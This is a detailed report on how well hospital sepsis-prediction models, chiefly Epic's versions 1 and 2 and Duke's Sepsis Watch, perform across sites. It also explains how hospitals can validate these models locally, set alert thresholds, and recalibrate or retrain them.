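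The model did no better in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The threshold was again 6, but the alert appeared in only 4.9% of visits, compared with 18% of hospitalisations in Michigan. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert. For half of those, it came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, which may account for some of the delay.

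The paper's main sensitivity figure, 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, is slightly too high because it counts 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but not within that window, as if they had no sepsis. Counting them as missed cases would lower the figure to about 10%. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that the population, which was 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, contributed to the poor result, but they give no accuracy figures by race or ethnicity to support this.

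### Nine hospitals, one formula

Single-hospital studies can't explain why results differ between hospitals. A 2023 analysis ran version 1 of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) later obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers who ran the 2023 analysis, for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

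| Hospital | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. It ranked patients little better than chance at hospitals A and B, which together account for about two fifths of the encounters.

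The link between sepsis rate and AUROC depends heavily on hospitals A and B. The correlation is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but only about −0.2 without those two, and the model did much better at hospital E, with a sepsis rate of 8.2%, than at hospital H, with 6.5%. A higher sepsis rate should not lower the AUROC by itself, because a pure prevalence shift does not change how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. For example, a patient having chemotherapy may have a fever and an abnormal blood count with or without sepsis. If this is right, the sepsis rate is mainly a marker for how ill a hospital's other patients are.

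The model was least able to help where sepsis was most common. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 replaced the fixed weights with boosted trees that a hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. The 2026 prospective study by Wong and colleagues was the first large test of version 2 at several health systems. Two members of the team had also worked on the 2021 Michigan paper. The study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025, including 7,401 with sepsis. All four systems had retrained the model before switching it on.

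| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
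| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 1 kept running silently on the same patients, so the two versions can be compared directly. Across sites, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, which also varied less between sites. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, or roughly 6 to 13 false alarms for each true one, while version 2 had 3 to 7 false alarms for each true one. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

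Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors having already acted. When Wong and colleagues judged it against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among the cases it detected, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

Epic's own figures for version 2 have also held up so far, with no gap like the one found for version 1. The company told Wong and colleagues that its internal tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Dutta and colleagues quote vendor AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, with a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. At Mass General Brigham, they measured an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20%.

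It is unclear how much of this is due to local retraining and how much to the better design, because the comparison is between a retrained model and one with fixed weights.

Even after retraining, hospitals needed different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. To catch 60%, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, while Emory would have caught more but with more false alarms. A hospital that copied another's threshold would have little idea how many alerts to expect.

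The 60% leaves out patients whom the study excluded because they met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, a threshold of 14 would have caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The alert burden also remains. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues also found no threshold at which most flagged patients had sepsis.

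The study was not designed to show whether version 2 saves lives, and there is little evidence on that question for either version. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that found a possible benefit, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert using Epic's model. That study identified sepsis patients by billing codes and compared those treated before and after the change. If the campaign around the alert led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even without any improvement in care.

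According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### Emergency visits and the AUROC

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between their four systems' results. Sepsis that begins before admission is probably easier to detect than sepsis that develops in hospital, and the two systems with the highest AUROCs had more of it. The two with the lowest AUROCs were large referral centres with more complicated patients. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they can produce a blood count. These explanations are impossible to separate because there are only four systems, and the ones with more sepsis that began before admission also had simpler patients.

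A further reason has more to do with who enters the calculation than with how well the model works. The Mass General Brigham data show this clearly, because Dutta and colleagues broke down the results by type of visit. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, they found:

| Type of visit | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
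| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| All encounters | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

The overall figure of 0.89 is much closer to the result for people who went home than to the result for those who stayed, although very few of the sepsis cases were among the people who went home. About 65% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compared an emergency patient who went home and did not have sepsis with a sepsis patient from outside that go-home group. Many of these pairs are easy to rank because they compare someone ill enough for a hospital bed with someone who has, say, a sprained ankle.

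An AUROC tends to rise when a study includes more short emergency visits. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.92, the median encounter lasted about five hours. At Michigan it lasted most of a day, and at Oregon Health & Science more than a day. Part of the higher AUROC at Emory and MetroHealth could therefore reflect their shorter encounters rather than better performance on comparable patients.

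The same caution applies to comparisons over time. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included people who came to the emergency department and left, so the change from 0.63 to 0.82 does not measure the improvement from version 1 to version 2. The side-by-side comparison is more reliable because it tested both versions on the same patients.

Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 18 gave the best balance for patients admitted from the emergency department, the group most relevant to a ward team. It would have caught 69% of sepsis cases with a PPV of about 20%, but it would have flagged 36% of these patients.

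Higher accuracy did not bring earlier warnings. The median warning time was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth, compared with 7.3 and 10.3 hours at the two referral centres. Patients who arrive with obvious signs of infection are easy to rank as high-risk, but doctors can often see those signs too. A model may rank patients less accurately on a cancer ward and still give earlier warnings there when it is right.

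### Epic's other models and the company's reply

Sepsis might be unusually hard to predict. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 external validations of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients, which provides a way to check this. Five of the models had more than one study.

| What the model predicts | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
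| Sepsis (version 1) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within about a year | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Every pooled figure is below Epic's, but the gaps vary widely. The deterioration model did about as well elsewhere as in Epic's tests. So did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which scored 0.89 in its only outside study and 0.90 in Epic's. The end-of-life model lost about a third of its margin over chance, the sepsis model about half (taking the middle of Epic's range), and the missed-appointment model slightly more than half.

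Patel and colleagues also count the readmission model among those that fell short, because its confidence interval does not overlap with Epic's. This is weak evidence, since the pooled interval runs from 0.68 to 0.73 and Epic's from 0.73 to 0.74. At three hospitals near Duke University, the model scored between 0.72 and 0.76. The worst result, 0.51, came from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, a narrow group whose members may have been too similar for the model to distinguish.

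The end-of-life model better illustrates how a change of patients can affect performance. Its AUROC was 0.82 among people aged 65 or over in the southeastern United States, but 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among hospitalized cancer patients. At the same threshold of 45, the model identified 23% of deaths in the general older population and 63% in the metastatic cancer group, but its specificity was 98% in the first group and 70% in the second.

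For all five models, differences between sites, rather than chance, accounted for at least 93% of the variation in results. The pooled average of 0.65 for sepsis comes from sites that ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, nine of them in the same network, so it poorly predicts performance at another hospital. The true average may be lower if hospitals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Most of the studies didn't report calibration, so the meta-analysis can't show whether the predicted risks were accurate.

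Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly tested first-generation models. A spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can adapt to local data, that the four-system study had independently validated it, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools.

This reply is fair for sepsis, because the 0.65 is a result for version 1. TechTarget's later article on the pediatric model wrongly cites it as evidence that Epic's adult model still underperforms. The reply is less convincing for organisations that have not yet upgraded. It also doesn't explain why Epic's published figures for several first-generation models were so much higher than what others found. Patel and colleagues list possible causes, including overfitting, differences between patients and changes over time, but they can't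 distinguish between these with their data.

### Sepsis in children

Epic also offers a sepsis model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed. A 2026 study in JAMA Pediatrics tested it on 166,943 emergency visits by children at eight facilities in New York. TechTarget reports that the model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases within 24 hours of arrival and that its positive predictive value was 3%.

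Sepsis occurred in about one visit in 880, so a low PPV was hard to avoid. The reported figures imply about 2,000 alerts, on little more than 1% of visits. Specificity must therefore have been close to 99%, higher than version 2's for adults at any of the four health systems, but there were still about 32 false alarms for each true one.

The rarity of sepsis does not explain the low sensitivity, though, because sensitivity depends only on the children who had sepsis. Of all the children in the study, 99.9% did not have sepsis, so a clinician could have been nearly certain that any given child was free of it without the software. The study's finding that 99% of children without an alert did not have sepsis is therefore nearly meaningless, although TechTarget takes it to mean that clinicians can be nearly certain about those children.

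Sensitivity was lower still for Black children, at 22%, and was also lower for children under five and at community emergency departments. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 189 cases in total, so each subgroup contained few children with sepsis. In the adult study, Wong and colleagues found that accuracy varied with each group's sepsis rate, but they found no other major differences by race, sex or age.

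Epic objected that the researchers had used the Phoenix criteria for sepsis, which differ from the definition the model was built on. This mismatch may explain some of the missed cases. But at a hospital that has adopted the Phoenix criteria, the model would still miss those children, and the hospital would need to know that.

The company also cited a more favourable study. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared care at two emergency departments before and after they introduced the model, across about 600,000 visits. Accuracy was again lower than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). They received their first antibiotics after 102 minutes instead of 112, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Changes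 in deaths and intensive-care admissions were too small to distinguish from chance.

A model that transfers badly can still come with better care. The study can't show how much the model itself contributed, because it had no comparison group of similar departments without the model. Each alert also prompted the team to gather for a quick discussion of the child, and the new routine may have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general.

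### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model developed at Duke University, has performed about as well outside Duke as within it. Duke trained the model on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence and so can respond to how they change. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROCs were 0.906, 0.919, 0.928 and 0.960, compared with 0.882 on held-out patients and 0.943 on later patients at Duke.

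These are impressive results for a model in a different state, at least four years after its training data, and during a pandemic. The conditions did favour it in some ways, however. All the patients came through emergency departments, where Epic's version 2 also does best. Summa is a community system, and the nine-hospital analysis suggests that this is where sepsis models should have the least trouble. (A preprint by Valan and colleagues reports that finding backwards, as worse performance at hospitals with less sepsis.)

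The model's performance at Summa also benefited from being tested on the same definition of sepsis it was trained to predict at Duke. Valan and colleagues used Duke's existing definition, which requires a blood culture order, signs of organ damage and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fever or a fast pulse. Version 1 of Epic's model did not have this advantage at Michigan. Duke's definition also resembles the one for US hospital quality reporting, under which version 2 of Epic's model reached its highest AUROC at Mass General Brigham, 0.94. Compared with that result, Summa's AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 do not look exceptional.

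The two models also differ less in false alarms than their reputations suggest. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, Sepsis Watch had a PPV of 16% to 24% at the four departments, compared with 13% to 26% for Epic's version 2. However, a Sepsis Watch alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, while an Epic alert counted if sepsis followed at any point in the stay. No one has yet run both models on the same patients.

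The test was also retrospective. Valan and colleagues ran the model on stored records, so no nurse at Summa saw an alert and a missing data feed could not interrupt the scores. Most of the researchers worked at Duke or at the company Cohere Med. A live trial by a team with no connection to the model would be stronger evidence.

Even in this favourable case, the emergency department with the highest AUROC of the four had the largest share of false alarms at 60% sensitivity. Sepsis Watch reached an AUROC of 0.960 at a standalone department in the town of Green, but its PPV there was 16%, most likely because a smaller share of patients had sepsis. If each site had set its alert threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model would have caught 76% of sepsis cases at Summa's main hospital in Akron and 27% in Green.

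## Testing and adjusting a model with local data before use

A site can get figures like Summa Health's 76% for Akron and 27% for Green only by running the model on its own patients. Summa could not have worked them out from Duke's results. The silent tests took eleven weeks at Tufts and five and a half months at Mass General Brigham, and several of the choices that most affected their results came before anyone calculated an AUROC.

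### Fixing the outcome and running in silent mode

The testers first write down what counts as a case and when it begins, even if they use a standard definition, because its criteria can be applied in different ways. Three teams have tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model against Sepsis-3, and each applied the criteria differently. Wong and colleagues required repeated doses of antibiotics and used the full organ-function score. Tuttle and colleagues, at Tufts, accepted an order for antibiotics and used a short bedside version of the score. Dutta and colleagues dated the onset from the first culture or antibiotic.

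The definition of sepsis also affects how early the warnings appear to be. On Mass General Brigham's records, the median lead time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours under the surveillance definition. After an analyst writes the definition as a database query, someone has to read charts to check that the query finds the right patients, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 charts.

The model then runs live with its scores hidden. Testing it on stored records is quicker, but can miss faults in the live system. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUROC had been 0.90, but in silent mode it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys among the obstructed ones, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected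 for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent silent datasets.

Testers also have to avoid excluding patients for reasons that nobody could know when the model produced its score. *DEPLOYR*, a description of software for running custom models inside a hospital's record system, notes that silent runs can expose this mistake, which is common in development datasets. Tuttle and colleagues made a related choice when they left out of the Tufts figures 119 hospitalisations in which sepsis began at the time of the first score. This is reasonable for judging predictions, but staff would still have had to find those patients some other way. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity from 62% to about 56%.

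The silent run needs to last longer when the outcome is rarer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London with only 1,052 admissions. That was workable because the model predicted length of stay, which every admission has. At Tufts's sepsis rate, the same number of admissions would have included about 35 sepsis cases.

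### Counting by patient or by prediction

Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalisations of 25,760 patients, including emergency visits, from mid-August to the end of October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the hospitalisations (3.3%). They used a score threshold of 25 and evaluated the same scores in two ways.

The patient-level evaluation used one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for the others it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 88% and a PPV of 14.5%. The model flagged 650 of the patients with sepsis in advance, with a median warning of two hours.

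For the *prediction-level* evaluation, every hour from two hours into each stay, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged the AUROCs from each hour of the stay, giving more weight to hours with more observations. The average was 0.62, and the PPV was about 4%. When they also muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

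The patient-level method is biased because it uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and the analyst knows when sepsis began but a nurse does not. Suppose a patient scores 40 on Monday, drops back to 10, and develops sepsis on Wednesday after a score of 30. The calculation omits Monday's alert, although a nurse had to respond to it. If the patient had never developed sepsis, the same alert would have counted as a false positive. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alerts, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

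Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the method tends to inflate accuracy. One part of it tends to lower measured accuracy, because a patient who stays a week without sepsis has the whole week to cross the threshold, compared with only eight hours for a patient with sepsis. This probably mattered less at Tufts, where more than half of the stays without sepsis lasted under eight hours.

However, the drop from 0.86 to 0.62 does not measure the size of this bias, because the two evaluations test the model on different tasks. In the hourly version, the model ranks only patients who are still in hospital at a given hour, such as hour 30. By then, the short emergency visits, which are easy to rank, are no longer included.

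Other teams found much smaller gaps. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell from 0.89 by encounter to 0.84 by prediction, also with an eight-hour window. At Wong and colleagues' four health systems, it fell by 0.03 to 0.07 with a four-hour window. Unlike Tufts, all of these sites had trained the model locally, which may explain part of the difference. How the teams averaged their results may explain more. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were also far more common at the start of a stay. If the other teams pooled predictions from all hours into one calculation, scoring patients higher early in their stay would by itself have raised the AUROC.

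The AUROC of 0.53 with muting probably understates how useful the alerts are. An alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false because it falls outside the eight-hour window, and it then hides later alerts that would have counted as correct. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened often, because patients who go on to develop sepsis commonly set off early alerts. At the bedside, an alert ten hours ahead might still have led someone to watch the patient more closely. Still, the result suggests that a hospital should test its muting rule along with the model.

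Prediction-level figures also depend heavily on the length of the time window. Wong and colleagues used three windows to calculate how many alerts staff would have to assess for each one followed by sepsis.

| Sepsis begins within | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

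The alerts are the same in each column, so the difference between 69 and 8 at Michigan comes only from the window. Patients with long stays also contribute more predictions, so they affect the result more.

Whether to count predictions or hospital stays depends on what staff have to do when an alert fires. If each alert interrupts a nurse, the hospital should count predictions. If the alert adds the patient to a list that a sepsis team reviews, stays are the better unit, and the last row of the table applies.

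### Uncertainty and subgroups

Accuracy figures from a few months of data are estimates, and analysts often use the bootstrap to show their uncertainty. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size at random from the test records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. At Tufts, the interval for the patient-level AUROC was 0.85 to 0.87.

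The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of cases, not total patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. With 100 cases and a measured sensitivity of 60%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. Van Calster and colleagues also warn against declaring a model valid because its AUROC exceeds a fixed value such as 0.7 or 0.8, a practice with no scientific basis.

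Subgroups have even fewer cases, but leaving out subgroup results can hide large differences. At Tufts, the effects of a threshold of 25 varied widely by age.

| Age | Hospitalisations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

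Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the hospitalisations but about 60% of the false alarms. Among patients under 34, the model caught only 19 of 54 cases, so its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. The overall AUROC of 0.86 shows neither problem. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across racial groups, although there were only 77 cases among Black patients and 93 among Asian patients.

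### Setting a threshold from costs and staffing

*Net benefit* puts the value of finding a case and the cost of a false alert on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The value p is the risk at which staff would be undecided about whether to act. If they would assess ten patients without sepsis to find one with it, p is 1/11, and each false positive subtracts a tenth of what a true positive adds. Using no model scores zero, so a negative score means that the alerts do more harm than good by the site's own standards. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of clinical usefulness, alongside predictive accuracy, among the steps of an external validation.

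Epic's score is not a probability, so a hospital can't set the threshold at p. It first has to decide how many false alerts are acceptable, then calculate the net benefit of different score thresholds. Dutta and colleagues' results allow a comparison of two thresholds at Mass General Brigham, where 29 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Threshold of 9 | Threshold that catches 60% of cases |
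|---|---|---|
| True positives | 24.2 | 17.6 |
| False positives | 187.3 | 70.5 |
| Net benefit at ten false alerts per true one | 24.2 − 18.7 = 5.5 | 17.6 − 7.1 = 10.6 |
| Net benefit at twenty false alerts per true one | 24.2 − 9.4 = 14.8 | 17.6 − 3.5 = 14.1 |

The lower threshold finds 6.6 more cases but produces 117 more false alerts, or about 18 for each extra case. A hospital that considers 18 too many should use the higher threshold. Dutta and colleagues found that the model had a net benefit only when they assumed that false alerts do little harm.

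Net benefit is positive only if the PPV is greater than p, so it also depends on whether alerts are counted by patient or by prediction. At Tufts, the alerts would have been worthwhile for a hospital that accepted more than six false alerts per true one when counting by patient, but it would have had to accept 24 when counting by prediction. Dismissing a single alert takes less work than assessing a patient, so the hospital might reasonably accept more false alerts, but it should make that decision deliberately.

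Net benefit also doesn't account for staff capacity. At a threshold of 25, the model would have flagged about 58 hospitalisations a day across the three Tufts hospitals. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, that would be nearly ten hours of work a day, not counting repeat alerts.

Some hospitals start from the workload instead. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a 2016 study, clinicians at Intermountain Medical Center set two targets for an emergency department alert system. It had to catch 80% of cases and produce fewer than 15 false positives a day, a workload the clinicians thought they could handle. That limit meant a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. Severe sepsis occurred in only 0.38% of visits, so if the system just met both targets, about 24 of every 25 alerts would still have been false.

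Sites that copy a threshold from elsewhere skip local testing and adjustment, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

### Separating different patients from a faulty model

If a model performs worse in a local test than in published results, the model may be faulty, or the site's patients may differ from those in the development data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell these causes apart. The first step is to ask where people will use the model.

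Developers who want to use a model at the hospitals that supplied its data can check it on patients from other hospitals. They weight those patients so that the mix resembles the development data, and then compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy in internal validation. A remaining gap suggests overfitting or a concept shift. A hospital that wants to adopt the model should instead split its own patients into those who resemble the development patients and those who don't, and measure accuracy in each group. Reweighting them would estimate accuracy for a different mix of patients from the one it treats.

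Both methods need a way to measure how closely a patient resembles those in the development data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on the development data, it rebuilds familiar records well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error indicates how unusual a patient is. The developers can share the autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing patient records.

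They tested this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. In each of five rounds, they used data from four hospitals to develop a model that predicted death within 30 days, then tested it on data from the fifth. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

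In the ordinary test, the models appeared to transfer poorly to four of the five hospitals. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that most of it came from differences between patients. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four. Weighting raised Hospital 5's rate only to 2.8%, so patients with similar records seem to have had a lower risk there, a difference that weighting by inputs can't correct. Doctors at Hospital 5 also went in through the femoral artery, in the groin, in only 56% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

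Azizmalayeri and colleagues split the patients at each of five hospitals into typical and unusual groups, and predictions were markedly worse for the unusual patients at all five. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few unusual patients, so the paper recommends using the model there as it is, with a filter that withholds predictions for those patients. At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, there were enough of them that the model should ideally be adapted to them.

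The evidence for these recommendations is limited. Each hospital had between 45 and 81 deaths, below the usual minimum of 100 for a validation. The Brier score also rises with the death rate, even if the model is no worse. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would score about 0.026 at a hospital with 2.7% mortality and 0.037 at one with 3.9%. Unusual patients may therefore have had worse scores because they died more often. The paper also reports a difference in AUROC between the two groups, which partly answers this objection.

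Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external validation. Adjusting for differences between patients raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from testing the models on patients who were more like one another and therefore harder to rank.

### Whether one external validation can be enough

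Some medical journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls this policy outdated because it encourages researchers to use whatever outside data are convenient, even if the sample is tiny or unrepresentative. According to both that guide and *Targeted validation*, a model may not need an immediate external validation if its development data are large and represent the setting where people will use it. On this view, a new setting requires a new assessment because a model can only be validated for a specific population.

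Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, arguing that every site should test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. Their main argument is that some inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as its patients' biology. They would ask how a model of hospital readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They see Epic's decision to fine-tune its sepsis model for each hospital as a tacit move away from a universal model.

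*From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed. Unlike a local test, external studies also show how much performance varies across sites before a hospital spends money on installation. For instance, Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, and the expected range for a new site was 0.63 to 0.87.

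That example also shows why external studies aren't enough. Even after 24 validations, a hospital could not know whether to expect 0.63 or 0.87. More studies would have made the average more precise, but the sites would still have differed. A hospital can therefore use external results to choose which model to test, but they are a poor guide to whether it should switch the model on.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching a model's validation to its planned use. A hospital that builds a model only for itself needs later tests on its own patients, ideally in silent mode. A company that sells a model widely also needs evidence from many institutions. Pike adds that the test sites should differ in how staff take measurements as well as in their patients, since a model may perform well despite one of these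 differences but not the other.

Youssef and colleagues probably expect too much of local validation when they say it can measure a model's clinical usefulness, cost-effectiveness and effect on workflow. A silent test can't measure these, so hospitals have to assess them once staff are using the model. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to learn much from a test.

### Adjusting the model

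If a local test goes badly, the first thing to check is the data feed. Retraining the hydronephrosis model, for example, would have been a poor response to a change in image format, because the team could correct the format directly. If the data are sound, the site can choose from the adjustments listed here from lightest to heaviest. The numbers of cases are rough guides, because the number needed depends on the model and the precision required.

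| Adjustment | What it repairs | Local cases needed | How it can overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many false alerts or missed cases, if the ranking is sound | About 100 | The site picks a threshold that looked best by chance |
| New intercept | Risks that are too high or too low overall, as after a prevalence shift | Dozens to 100 | The test period had unusually many or few cases |
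| New intercept and slope | Risks that are also too extreme or too moderate | 100 to 200 | A few patients with extreme scores determine the slope |
| Refitting | A concept shift, where inputs have different effects at the site | Hundreds or more, rising with the number of inputs | The new weights reflect chance patterns |
| Fine-tuning | A concept shift in a complex model | Hundreds to thousands | Too much training erases what the model learned elsewhere |
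| Retraining | New inputs, a new outcome definition or very different practice | Thousands | The model learns local shortcuts as well as chance patterns |

A new *threshold* leaves the scores alone. It can't help if the model ranks patients badly, and it doesn't make the stated risks correct.

The next two adjustments use the formula

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

where p is the model's original risk, p′ is the corrected one, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Changing only the *intercept*, a, while keeping b at 1 multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The prevalence correction is a special case in which that factor comes from the prevalence at the two sites. A site with outcome data can instead choose a so that the predicted number of cases matches the observed number. With 100 cases, chance alone makes that number uncertain by about 20% either way, and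 with 20 cases, by about 44%.

According to *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025), updating heart-disease models for the local prevalence made them less likely to cause harm at a new site. Harm here means a net benefit below that of using no model.

The *slope*, b, corrects risks that are too spread out or too close together. An overfitted model typically gives risks that are too extreme, which calls for a slope below 1. Suppose local data give a = −0.8 and b = 0.5. A stated risk of 90% then becomes 57%, 50% becomes 31%, and 10% becomes 13%. The order of the patients by risk stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

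The COVID-19 model shows why these two numbers may need different treatment. Its average slope was 0.50, with an expected range of 0.34 to 0.66 at a new site. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but its expected range was much wider, from 0.23 to 1.89. Nearly every site would have needed a lower slope, so the developers could have made most of that correction once for all sites. Predicted risk was too high overall at some sites and too low at others, so each site would have needed its own intercept.

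*Refitting* keeps the same inputs but re-estimates their weights from local data. Unlike any of the lighter adjustments, it can change how the model ranks patients. It suits a simple model with ten or so inputs much better than one with 66 inputs and hundreds of trees. Shrinking the new weights towards the original ones reduces the risk of overfitting, because each weight then changes only as far as the local data support.

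*Fine-tuning* continues training the existing model on local records. *Retraining* starts from scratch, possibly with new inputs. These terms can be misleading. Wong and colleagues describe the local version of Epic's model as fine-tuned, while Dutta and colleagues call theirs locally trained. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the model's design, inputs and training settings, and hospital staff matched each input to its local equivalent before training. A hospital should ask its vendor exactly what will change, especially because a larger adjustment may raise questions about regulatory approval.

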